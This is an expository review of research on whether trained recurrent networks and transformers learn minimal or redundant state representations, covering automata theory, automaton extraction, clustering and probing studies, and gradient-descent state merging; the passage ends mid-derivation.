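# Do trained sequence models learn minimal or redundant representations of their environments?

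## What makes a state space minimal

A sequence model is a program that reads a string of symbols one at a time and either predicts the next symbol or sorts the whole string into a class. Large language models are the most familiar kind. The strings usually come from a structured environment, such as a board game, a street grid or an arithmetic procedure. To answer correctly, the model needs an internal record of its history, the symbols it has read so far, but it seldom needs the whole history. For example, someone adding up a column of figures only needs to remember the running total as they go.

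According to automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies machines that move between states, each task has a smallest set of states needed to get every answer right. This set is unique except for the names of the states. Ordinary training does not require a neural network to find it, because training rewards correct outputs, and a network that uses ten internal states where two would be enough can be just as correct.

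The difference matters for comparing models and for applying an explanation of one model to another. If every accurate model learned the minimal state space, the states of any two would correspond one to one. If accurate models learn redundant states, meaning several internal states where the task needs one, we can only be sure that each model's states map many-to-one onto the minimal states. Two models that always give the same answers may then have no direct correspondence between their states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) conclude that different animals may likewise learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm, which complicates comparing their neural activity. Conversely, a model can merge histories that the task requires it to distinguish.

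Most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network carries one vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. It computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new symbol and $h_t$ the new hidden state, and its output depends on $h_t$ alone. A transformer computes a vector at every position, layer by layer, and each layer can use the vectors of all earlier positions. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) write that a recurrent network filters information as it arrives, while a transformer keeps its whole context and often doesn't select what is relevant until it has to answer. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) expresses the same contrast in a single formula by treating the transformer as a recurrent network whose state is a matrix that gains rows as the input grows. Limiting the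 matrix to one row gives an ordinary recurrent network. A recurrent network therefore has to compress its input, while a transformer does not, and what should count as a transformer's state is a separate question.

### Histories and their futures

An automaton consists of a set of states, a start state, a transition for each state and input symbol, and an output for each state, often just "accept" or "reject". The standard small example is parity. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and after each symbol the machine must output 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. Two states are enough, and the machine switches between them only when it reads a 1.

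Van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks on this task using every string up to length 10. Counting the empty string, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 histories. They form a tree in which each history branches into the two that extend it by one symbol, and a machine with a separate state for each node would reproduce the training data perfectly. But the task only requires distinguishing the 1,024 histories with an even number of 1s, including the empty string, from the 1,023 with an odd number, so two states are enough. Both machines give the same output for every training string, but only the two-state machine can process an eleventh symbol, because the tree has no transitions after the tenth.

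Two histories can be grouped into one state if they are future-equivalent, meaning that every continuation gives the same outputs after both. In *The Myhill–Nerode theorem and the Minimal Deterministic Automaton*, MacIver defines a test as a string $t$ added to the end of two histories $u$ and $v$. The test distinguishes them if a correct machine must accept one of $ut$ and $vt$ and reject the other. An automaton that put $u$ and $v$ in the same state would also be in the same state after $ut$ and $vt$, so it would get one of them wrong. Every correct automaton must therefore keep distinguishable histories in separate states.

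Histories that no test distinguishes can share a state. Let $[u]$ be the class of all histories future-equivalent to $u$, and let reading the symbol $a$ take $[u]$ to $[ua]$. The merged machine's transitions are well defined because the result doesn't depend on which member of the class we pick. If some test $t$ distinguished $ua$ from $va$, then the test $at$ would distinguish $u$ from $v$, so $u$ and $v$ would not be in the same class.

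This construction is central to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which says that a finite automaton exists for a task exactly when the number of classes is finite. Balanced brackets have infinitely many classes, because each depth of nesting needs a different number of closing brackets. When the number is finite, the minimal automaton has one state per class. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) states that this is the only automaton of its size for the task, up to the labelling of the states. For parity, the empty test separates even histories from odd ones, and no test separates two histories of the same parity, so the minimal automaton has two states. When a source emits symbols at random, probability distributions over what follows replace the verdicts, and the classes are called causal states.

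### The middle of a map

Category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, arrives at the same automaton without counting states. According to Arbib and Manes's *Machines in a Category*, the main motivation for this approach came from work on automata that process trees instead of strings, and from the search for a theory covering both automata and the linear systems of control engineering. The approach starts from two very large machines.

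In the machine of all histories, each state is the string read so far, and reading a symbol appends it to that string. There is exactly one structure-preserving map from this machine to any other automaton for the same task. It sends each history to the state the automaton reaches after reading it. Category theorists call an object with this property "initial".

The other is the machine of all behaviours. Each of its states is a table of verdicts, with one entry for every possible continuation. Reading the symbol $a$ removes the entries for continuations that do not begin with $a$ and deletes the leading $a$ from the rest. Every automaton has exactly one map into this machine, which sends each state to the table of verdicts the automaton would output from that state. An object with this property is called final.

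Composing the two maps sends each history $u$ to a table whose entry for the continuation $v$ is the correct verdict on $uv$. Two histories get the same table exactly when they are future-equivalent. For parity, the infinitely many histories produce only two tables, one giving the parity of the continuation and the other its opposite. Any function can be split into a map onto the set of its outputs, followed by a map that places this set in the larger target without merging any outputs. Here, the outputs are the tables that histories produce, and these tables are the states of the minimal automaton. Van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva (2017), in *CALF*, a framework for algorithms that learn automata, attribute the concrete form of this construction to Nerode.

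One half of the split makes the middle reachable, meaning that every state in it comes from some history, and the other makes it observable, meaning that no two states in it have the same table. "Observable" comes from control theory, where it describes systems whose state can be worked out from their outputs. In *Minimal Realization of Machines in Closed Categories*, Goguen (1972) proved that a machine is minimal exactly when it has both properties, though he calls the second "reduced". Michael Arbib and Ernest Manes gave a version of the theory in *Adjoint machines, state-behavior machines, and duality* (1975), again by factoring a map from inputs to responses through its image.

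*Automata Minimization* (Colcombet and Petrişan, 2017) shows that, starting from any automaton for the task, discarding unreachable states and then merging those with equal behaviour gives the same minimal automaton as merging first and discarding afterwards. It also shows that the same diagram yields the minimal weighted automaton when sets are replaced by vector spaces and arbitrary functions by linear maps. A weighted automaton assigns each string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it.

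### Why a correct model always contains the minimal states

Goguen's paper shows that any reachable machine with the right behaviour has exactly one map to the minimal machine, and that this map is onto, meaning it covers every state of the minimal machine. This result affects how to interpret nearly all the experimental evidence.

Suppose a recurrent network gives the correct output after every possible string, and two histories leave it with the same hidden vector. As van Rossem and Saxe point out, the network then applies the same update to the same vector, so its outputs agree for every continuation. Since those outputs are correct, the two histories are future-equivalent. Each hidden vector therefore belongs to exactly one class of histories, and the map sends the vector to that class. The map covers every class because every class contains some history, and the network has a vector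 for that history. The theorem covers only "reachable" vectors, those that some string actually produces, and not the other points in the network's vector space.

Decoding the minimal state from a network therefore doesn't show that the network's representation is minimal. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads a variable out of a network's internal vectors, and take high accuracy as evidence that the network represents the variable. But if the network never errs, some decoder for the minimal state must exist. For parity, the network's own output layer is one. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the decoder may be, so the success of a simple linear probe does show something about how the vectors are laid out, but not whether the network keeps two vectors for the task or two thousand. That depends on whether the map from vectors to minimal states is one-to-one. *What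 Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to standard probes: when several different state mappings can be decoded from a network's vectors, the probe cannot show which of them the network uses.

Nobody can test a network on every string. Van Rossem and Saxe tested their parity networks on strings up to length 10,000, which is strong evidence that the networks are always correct, but not proof. If a network is correct only up to some length, two strings with equal vectors are guaranteed to have the same correct outputs only for continuations that keep both within that length.

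The argument also requires the hidden vector to be the only information the network carries forward. A transformer's vector at the last position does not meet that condition, because later positions can still attend to earlier ones. Two histories might share a vector there and have different futures. The argument does hold for the whole matrix of vectors, but the result is not very useful, because a matrix that gains a row with every symbol hardly compresses anything.

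### A walk on five positions

Parity is a simple case because the current output identifies the state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues used an environment where it does not. An agent starts at position 1 on a line of positions, five in their largest version. It can move left, stay or move right, except that it cannot move left from position 1 or right from position 5. In the training walks, the agent chooses uniformly at random among the legal moves, and the model's task is to predict the next one.

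The five positions form three classes if we compare only the next move. The legal moves are stay and right at position 1, left and stay at position 5, and all three at positions 2, 3 and 4. The probabilities give the same classes, since each legal move has probability one half at the ends and one third in the middle. Two histories are next-token-equivalent if they lead to positions in the same class.

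Future-equivalence is finer. Two moves left in a row are legal from position 3 and illegal from position 2. Two moves right are legal from position 3 and illegal from position 4. Either pair separates 2 from 4. So there are five classes, one for each position. (An automaton that had to judge every string would need a sixth state to collect walks that have already broken a rule. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, include such a reject state. A model that meets only legal walks has no use for it.)

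Moore's algorithm, one of the classical methods surveyed in *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010), shows how the two groupings relate. It first groups states by verdict. It then splits any class whose members lead, on some symbol, to different classes, and repeats this until a round changes nothing. When the verdict is "legal so far", stopping after the first round gives next-token equivalence. The five positions start in one class, split into three after the first round and five after the second, and stay the same in the third.

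The gap widens on longer lines. A line of 101 positions still has only three next-token classes, but it has 101 classes of future-equivalent histories. The shortest continuation that distinguishes position 50 from position 51 is fifty moves to the left.

A recurrent network whose hidden state recorded only the three next-token classes could not run correctly. From "somewhere in the middle", a step left may or may not reach the wall, and the hidden state would not determine which. Such a representation is too coarse because it gives one state to histories that are not future-equivalent. This is consistent with a result by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, who prove that a model recovers the automaton's full set of legal strings if and only if its next-token predictions are right after every history. A recurrent network must keep all five positions distinct to meet that condition, because its predictions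 must still be right two moves later. A model that is almost always right may still merge positions wrongly, since the rare histories where it fails may be the only ones that expose the error. A transformer is less constrained, because it can recompute the answer from the whole walk at each step.

Some other things a model's state might record are these:

| What the state records | Distinct states | Compared with the minimal automaton |
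|---|---|---|
| Which moves are legal now | 3 | Too coarse |
| The position | 5 | Minimal |
| The position, and whether the number of moves so far is odd or even | 10 | Redundant |
| The position and the last move | 14 | Redundant |
| The whole walk | No limit | Redundant |

The fourteen states are three at position 1 (arrived by left, arrived by stay, or not yet moved), three at each middle position, and two at position 5. Redundant states are distinct internal states reached by future-equivalent histories. Both the ten-state and the fourteen-state network have redundant states, and both would be perfectly accurate.

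The ten-state and fourteen-state networks always give the same outputs, but neither network's states can be translated directly into the other's. The walks "stay" and "stay, stay" both end at position 1 with the same last move, so they leave the fourteen-state network in the same state. They leave the ten-state network in different states because one walk has an odd number of moves and the other an even number. The walks "stay, stay" and "right, left" both end at position 1 after an even number of moves, so they leave the ten-state network in the same state, but their last moves differ, so the fourteen-state network ends in different states. The only information the two networks' states share is which of the five positions the walk has reached.

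The labels in the table apply to whole representations, but a trained network can be redundant in one place and too coarse in another. For example, it might use several states for position 1 but only one for both positions 3 and 4. Its total number of states could then be five by accident.

### Three measures that can disagree

Counting states requires a rule for when two states are the same, and such a rule is hard to define for vectors of real numbers. If only identical vectors count as the same state, two hidden vectors that differ in the ninth decimal place are different states.

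Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last position. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's parameters. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that separate the prompts. A random initialization therefore avoids the set where the distance is zero with probability one, and a finite number of gradient steps does not move the network onto it.

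The theorem assumes a bounded prompt length and smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU, and its conclusion can fail if the numbers are deliberately rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

If every distinct vector counts as a state, a transformer of this type therefore has 2,047 states for the 2,047 parity histories, whatever it has learned. The theorem also covers random initialization, so the count is the same before training and can't measure what training changed. A useful count has to treat nearby vectors as one state, and the result depends on the distance threshold.

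Minimality can also be measured by the number of dimensions the states occupy, which can vary independently of the number of states. Consider a recurrent network with a single unit that starts at 0 and updates by $h_t = (h_{t-1} + x_t + 1)/3$, where $x_t$ is 0 or 1. The base-3 digits of $h_t$ list the symbols read so far, most recent first, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 2 for a 1. Every history gets its own number, so the representation is as redundant as possible, but all 2,047 states lie on a line and occupy only one dimension. A network that holds exactly the five positions of the walk could place them along a line or give each one its own perpendicular axis, and its state space would be minimal either way.

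When all the maps are linear, as in a weighted automaton, dimension is the natural measure of size, but the minimum still depends on which maps are allowed. A linear machine for parity needs two numbers. It starts at (1, 0), swaps the entries whenever it reads a 1, and outputs the second entry. If the update may also add a constant, one number is enough, starting at 0 and going from $s$ to $1 - s$ on each 1. Goguen noted that machines with such added constants can be simpler than any purely linear machine for the same behaviour. He also noted that continuous, nonlinear machines have no convenient number describing the state space that could be minimized. Minimality there depends entirely on the map from other machines. Neural networks with real-valued hidden states are closer to this case than to the finite one, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how minimal a network is.

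The third measure, decodable information, depends on the decoder. A lookup table can recover the entire string from the single unit above. A linear probe on one unit is only a threshold, so it cannot recover even the parity, because even and odd histories alternate along the line. The injectivity theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful decoder could also recover the full prompt from a language model's last vector. That vector therefore contains information about every property of the prompt, including properties that have no influence on the output.

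Successfully decoding a superfluous variable does not prove redundancy either. If a network has exactly five states for the walk, a probe trained to guess the last move will still beat chance, because an agent at position 1 cannot have arrived by moving right and an agent at position 5 cannot have arrived by moving left. A fair test holds the position fixed. If a probe can recover the last move among walks that all end at position 3, the network has at least two states for that position, while the task needs only one.

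## Reading an automaton out of a recurrent network

To extract an automaton from a recurrent network, researchers run the network on many strings, record the hidden vectors, sort them into a finite number of groups, and treat each group as a state. They find the transitions by checking which group the network moves to after each symbol. Sorting the vectors is the hard part. In their parity networks, van Rossem and Saxe could treat vectors as one state once they became indistinguishable. But many trained networks produce clouds of similar vectors, so the number of states depends partly on how the method divides the clouds.

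### Grids and clusters

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the space of hidden activations into a grid. Each hidden unit's activation lay between 0 and 1, and they cut that range into $q$ equal parts, which gives $q^N$ cells for a network with $N$ units. The procedure starts in the cell that contains the initial vector, feeds in each symbol, and adds a state whenever the network lands in a new cell. A standard minimization algorithm then merges the future-equivalent states.

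In a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the same group tracked a network with four hidden units as it learned to reject strings containing three 0s in a row, a task whose minimal automaton has four states. The number of extracted states rose early in training and fell later. Finer grids gave more states before minimization, but once the network had learned the task, every grid gave four states after minimization. Giles and colleagues also noticed that the unminimized automata all seemed to differ, even when they had the same number of states.

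An automaton extracted from a network can be more accurate than the network itself. In one experiment, on a randomly generated task with ten minimal states, the networks misclassified a small share, usually under 1%, of the 65,535 strings up to length 15, while the best extracted automaton made no errors. Extraction had removed the network's errors, so the automaton was not a faithful description of the network's behaviour.

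Grids don't scale well. Splitting each of 50 hidden units into only two parts gives $2^{50}$ cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this and often had more than 60,000 states after 1,000 seconds without completing the automaton. Clustering the observed vectors avoids the empty cells. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, and if it is too small, the clusters join histories with different futures. As Weiss and colleagues point out, a method that fixes its groups beforehand cannot detect this.

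### Learning from queries

Weiss and colleagues used L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton by sending two kinds of query to a "teacher". The teacher answers a membership query by accepting or rejecting one string. In an equivalence query, L\* proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a string the automaton misclassifies. L\* keeps a table with histories as rows and test continuations as columns. Two histories whose rows differ need separate states, as in the Myhill–Nerode construction. Each counterexample adds a new column to the table. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, but with both kinds of query L\* needs only polynomial time, according to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which applies the approach to transformers.

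With a recurrent network as the teacher, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly, because that would mean checking every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton, built by dividing the network's vector space into cells. They begin with a single cell and explore both automata in parallel. Suppose two histories reach the same cell but different states of the automaton that L\* has proposed. Some continuation separates those two states, so they run the network on both histories with that continuation added. Either the network's output differs from the proposed automaton's on at least one of these strings, which yields a counterexample, or the network classifies the two strings differently, and the procedure splits the cell.

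The method recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita languages in under two seconds. These languages are sets of binary strings that Masaru Tomita published in 1982, and they have become the standard benchmark. The method also recovered the exact target language from 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages.

The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

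Some networks may not match any finite automaton. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, note that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton recognizes. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on one such language, balanced brackets. Each counterexample let the automaton handle one more level of nesting, and they stopped the process at a time limit.

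### Minimal output from any network

L\* proposes only minimal automata. It builds their states from the network's verdicts, so two networks that give the same verdicts lead to the same automaton, however many hidden vectors each one uses. Weiss and colleagues present this as an advantage, since every state in the result corresponds to a real difference in the network's behaviour. But a small automaton from L\* is therefore no evidence that the network's own state space is small. Their rougher automaton doesn't measure redundancy either. The procedure splits a cell only when the cell joins histories with different futures. Redundancy would appear as several cells corresponding to one state of the proposed automaton, and the procedure does nothing when that happens.

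A final minimization step has the same effect. All correct automata for a task minimize to the same automaton, so the network's accuracy explains why Giles and colleagues obtained four states from every grid. Evidence of redundancy has to come from the number of states before minimization or from the distances between vectors.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, report both counts. They trained a network with ten hidden units on each Tomita language. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to pass the hidden vector through 8 or 16 units that each take the value −1, 0 or 1. They inserted the autoencoder into the recurrent loop and counted each distinct combination of these values as a state.

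| Language: accepted strings | 8 code units: states before → after minimization | 16 code units: states before → after minimization | Minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only 1s | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 | 2 |
| 2: repetitions of 10 | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 | 3 |
| 3: no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 | 5 |
| 4: no 000 | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 | 4 |
| 5: even number of 0s and of 1s | 192 → 115 | 316 → 4 | 4 |
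| 6: numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 100 → 12 | 518 → 11 | 3 |
| 7: 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any may be absent) | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 | 5 |

The network for language 7 yields 25 states with one autoencoder and 107 with the other, so even the count before minimization depends partly on the autoencoder. The count is useful for comparing networks when the autoencoder stays fixed. For language 5, inserting the smaller autoencoder reduced accuracy to 96%, and the extracted automaton had 115 states because it recognized a different language that needs more states. A minimized count above the true minimum indicates errors rather than redundancy.

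Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimization also hides how a network works. They studied networks that play Atari games. The machine extracted from one Pong network had 383 states before minimization and 3 after, and the machine from a Breakout network went from 2,479 to 8. A single state in the minimized Pong machine covered frames that a person would see as quite different situations. In the unminimized Pong machine, the next state never depended on what was on the screen. The game was deterministic, and the machine ran through a fixed sequence of states that the three-state machine does not show. Most of the states in this sequence marked the point reached in the game.

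These Atari figures probably overstate the redundancy. Koul and colleagues used a minimizer designed for machines with missing transitions, which it can fill in in any way. Most combinations of state and screen never occurred in the recorded games, so the minimizer may merge states that would have different futures in a less predictable game.

### Merging the nodes of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, developed a method that makes the earlier count easy to follow through training. They start with a small sample of strings and build a prefix tree, which has one node for every history that begins a string in the sample. Each node $q$ carries the network's verdict on that history and the hidden vector $\phi(q)$ that the network reaches after reading it. The algorithm merges two nodes $q_i$ and $q_j$ if they meet two conditions:

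- The verdicts agree: both histories are accepted or both are rejected.
- The vectors point in nearly the same direction: $\cos(\phi(q_i), \phi(q_j)) > 1 - \kappa$.

The researcher chooses the tolerance $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The merged node keeps the vector of $q_j$ and takes on both nodes' transitions. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton process strings longer than any in the sample. Minimization alone could not do this, because it doesn't change which strings are accepted, and the prefix tree rejects every string it doesn't contain. After merging, Merrill and Tsilivis minimize the automaton to make it easier to read and evaluate.

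Suppose, for example, that a parity network also tracks the last symbol. The 15 histories up to length 3 then produce five different vectors: one for the empty history and one for each combination of parity and last symbol. If these vectors point in clearly different directions, merging reduces the 15 nodes to five states, and minimization reduces the five to two. A network that tracks only parity has two states after merging and still has two after minimization.

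The choice of $\kappa$ has a theoretical basis. The networks use the tanh function, whose output approaches −1 or 1 for large inputs. If every unit were exactly at −1 or 1, a network with $d$ units would have finitely many possible vectors and would literally be a finite automaton. Two such vectors that differ in a single unit have cosine $1 - 2/d$, which is 0.98 for 100 units, so $\kappa = 0.01$ keeps them apart. Merrill and Tsilivis prove a version for networks that are only close to this limit. If each vector, scaled to length 1, lies within $\epsilon$ of its limiting version, then a merge is safe whenever

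$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \epsilon\right).$$

For $d = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, this requires $\epsilon$ to be below about 0.03. In practice, they did not measure $\epsilon$, but found that a very small $\kappa$ followed by minimization was enough.

They trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units on the seven Tomita languages, using 100,000 strings of length 100 per language and an accept-or-reject label after every symbol. They used far fewer strings for extraction, all of length 10, and set $\kappa = 0.01$ except when testing other values. With 300 strings, the method found the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6 on all five random samples. It found the correct automaton for language 7 on three of the five, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. A k-means baseline also succeeded on the first six languages but reached only 57% accuracy on language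 7.

Their test of different tolerances on language 2 shows both ways of going wrong. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the algorithm merged so much that the automaton accepted only the empty string. At $\kappa = 0.4$ it was correct and almost minimal. At $\kappa = 0.01$ it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization reduced to two. (Merrill and Tsilivis leave out the state for strings that can no longer be accepted, so some of their minimal counts are one lower than those in the table above.)

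All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the development strings within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about twenty more. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states after merging but before minimization tended to fall during this extra training, despite some sharp upward spikes. Extraction also became easier. For language 6, the network yielded the correct automaton from far fewer strings after 20 epochs than after 2, although its accuracy on the development strings was perfect at both points.

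The number of states after minimization also fell to the true minimum with further training. This is weak evidence about redundancy, because a correct automaton would have minimized to the true minimum from the start, so the excess states at earlier epochs must come from mistakes in extraction. The fall in the number of states before minimization is better evidence, since the network's accuracy was already perfect and $\kappa$ stayed the same.

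A lower state count at a fixed tolerance can mean that two well-separated groups of vectors have joined, or that the vectors within one loose group have moved closer together. Merrill and Tsilivis found that the networks' weights grew during training, which would push the tanh units towards −1 and 1 and could tighten groups without joining any. They speculate that this may be one explanation for the lower count and, more broadly, that training by gradient descent may itself be a process of state merging. Their experiments measured the number of states but did not test why it fell.

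Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the algorithm to real-valued inputs by labelling each transition with a range of values. Their automata had the minimal number of states on both the original Tomita languages and numerical versions of them. Their procedure also includes minimization, so this result confirms that the extraction works but doesn't show how many states the networks used.

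### When a decoder finds only groups of states

The minimal automaton for a benchmark language is known, so one can also skip extraction and try to read the automaton's current state from the network's hidden vector. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *Representing Formal Languages* for about 500 randomly generated languages whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They trained one network per language on 1,000 strings, half of which belonged to the language, and then trained decoders to predict the minimal automaton's state from the hidden vector.

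The decoders were not very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues then merged minimal states step by step, each time choosing the pair whose merger improved decoding the most. Any merger makes decoding easier because it leaves fewer classes, so they also tried merging random pairs for comparison. That worked less well. A few of the chosen mergers were usually enough for the decoder to reach 90% accuracy. In a language of simple email addresses, the first mergers joined states that read the same kind of letter sequence at different places in the address. In a language of dates, they joined states at the same position in the string. Michalenko and colleagues concluded that the networks represent groups of minimal states, which they call "superstates".

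If this is literally true, the networks are too coarse, and a fully correct recurrent network cannot be too coarse. But the networks in the study only had to reach a threshold accuracy, and 1,000 strings leave many continuations untested, so the networks may well have made such errors.

The alternative is that the vectors were different and the decoders failed to separate them. Michalenko and colleagues reply that even a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than it needed never reached zero error on its own training data. Some of the vectors being identical would explain this, since no decoder can separate identical inputs. But it could also happen if the vectors were distinct and very close together, because training may not find a boundary between them. The recurrent network could still use the small differences between such vectors if its later updates enlarge them. The decoders' low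 accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the vectors were identical. A more direct test is to take two histories from one supposed superstate, append a continuation that should be accepted after one and rejected after the other, and check whether the network classifies both resulting strings correctly.

### Do clusters match the true states?

A larger study suggests that the networks' training was the main problem. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained 1,416 networks on 59 languages, including one from Michalenko and colleagues' study. They used four types of recurrent network in three sizes and trained each network on 50,000 strings until it had perfect validation accuracy for three epochs in a row. They then analysed the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy on separate test strings,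 using roughly 10,000 hidden vectors from each.

Logistic regression, a linear decoder, correctly identified the minimal state of every vector in 1,235 of the 1,350 networks, or 91%. The decoder was fitted and scored on the same vectors, but 10,000 points are far too many for a linear rule to separate by chance in networks this small. So most of these networks keep the minimal states apart, and a linear decoder is usually strong enough to recover them. In three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed during training, the clusters matched the true states better as accuracy rose. Michalenko and colleagues therefore most likely found superstates because many of their networks had not fully learned the languages, though differences in the languages may have contributed.

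Muškardin and colleagues then removed the labels and tested whether clustering alone would find the states. They called a clustering perfect if no cluster contained vectors from two different minimal states. When k-means had as many clusters as there were minimal states ($n$), it produced a perfect clustering for 49 networks. That number rose to 209 with $2n$ clusters, 432 with $4n$, 629 with $6n$ and 783 (58%) with $8n$. The researchers conclude that recurrent networks learn non-minimal representations.

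The k-means results alone don't establish this. Smaller clusters are less likely to contain a mixture, so adding clusters improves the results regardless of what the network has learned. If every vector has its own cluster, the clustering is trivially perfect. One setting of another method, mean shift, came close to this extreme. It was perfect for 1,331 networks but used an average of 391 clusters for about 2,500 vectors. K-means can also fail with $n$ clusters on a network that has exactly $n$ groups, if the groups are stretched out or very unequal in size. Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from the perfect clusterings and found that all were non-minimal, but an automaton with one state for each of $4n$ clusters would almost certainly be non-minimal.

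Methods that look for gaps between groups give better evidence, because the number of clusters isn't fixed in advance. One of these, DBSCAN, joins points that lie within a set distance of each other in a dense region. For the 1,350 networks, the average number of clusters fell from 200 to 99 as this distance rose from 0.5 to 1.5. Both figures are well above the minimal automata's average of about eight states, but a count that changes this much with the distance suggests loosely spread vectors more than a definite number of redundant states.

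The result was clearer in a second experiment with 95 networks. Muškardin and colleagues set the weights by hand so that each network had a separate group of vectors for every combination of minimal state and input symbol, added noise to the weights, and trained the networks back to perfect accuracy. DBSCAN found between 20 and 25 clusters on average over the same range of distances, and mean shift found 24 or 25 at two of its settings, although the minimal automata had only about seven states. Several methods found roughly three clusters per minimal state, so these networks almost certainly had redundant states, but they had started with them. The experiment shows that gradient descent can restore perfect accuracy without removing existing redundancy, at least when training stops soon afterwards. Merrill and Tsilivis saw their state counts fall when they kept training past perfect accuracy.

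## How gradient descent merges states in recurrent networks

Van Rossem and Saxe propose a mechanism for the state merging that Merrill and Tsilivis suspected, and test it on parity networks small enough to follow every state through training. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. Since the loss depends only on the network's outputs, any tendency to merge states must come from the sequence of weight updates.

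### From a tree to a finite automaton

The network had one recurrent layer of 100 units with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Van Rossem and Saxe initialized it with small random weights and trained it for 1,000 epochs on every string up to length 10. They did not use regularization, a penalty added to favour simple solutions.

At each epoch they extracted an automaton, treating two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation. At first the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs, because small random weights map all histories to nearly the same hidden vector. It then grew into a full tree with a separate state for each history. At about the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state.

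The error on longer strings hardly changed until the ten-symbol histories merged with shorter ones, and then it fell suddenly at every length. While the automaton is still a tree, an eleventh symbol takes the network to a vector that training never shaped. Merging the ten-symbol histories only with each other doesn't fix this, because the training data only cover what comes after shorter histories. Once they have merged with shorter ones, the eleventh symbol and every later one lead to vectors that the network already handles correctly.

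Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between vectors never decreased during training, so an overall contraction of the vectors does not explain why the number of states fell.

### Two ways to remove an error

Suppose two histories have the same target output, and the network already gives the right output after one of them. Because the output depends continuously on the hidden vector, moving the other history's vector towards the first's also moves its output towards the target. Merging nearby vectors can therefore be the fastest way to reduce the loss.

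Van Rossem and Saxe model this idea with two histories whose hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ are close together. Let $N$ be the number of continuations that follow both histories in the training data. For each continuation $i$, a smooth map $y_i$ takes the hidden vector to the network's output at the end of that continuation. In a real network, the same weights determine the vectors and all the maps. Van Rossem and Saxe instead treat $h_1$, $h_2$ and every $y_i$ as directly adjustable by gradient descent, assuming that a large enough network has this freedom. They also treat each map as linear over the short distance between the two vectors.

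Three quantities then describe the pair:

- $D$ is the squared distance between the vectors.
- $P$ is the squared difference between the two predicted outputs, averaged over the $N$ continuations.
- $w$ is the average of $\|dy_i\|^2 - dy_i \cdot dy_i^*$, where $dy_i$ is the difference between the two predictions and $dy_i^*$ is the difference between the two targets. The vectors approach each other when $w$ is positive and move apart when it is negative.

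If the targets agree after every continuation, each $dy_i^*$ is zero and $w$ equals $P$. The equations are then easiest to read in terms of $D$ and the ratio $R = P/D$, which measures how steeply the outputs change between the two vectors:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\frac{P}{2\tau_h}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -\frac{P}{2N\tau_y}.$$

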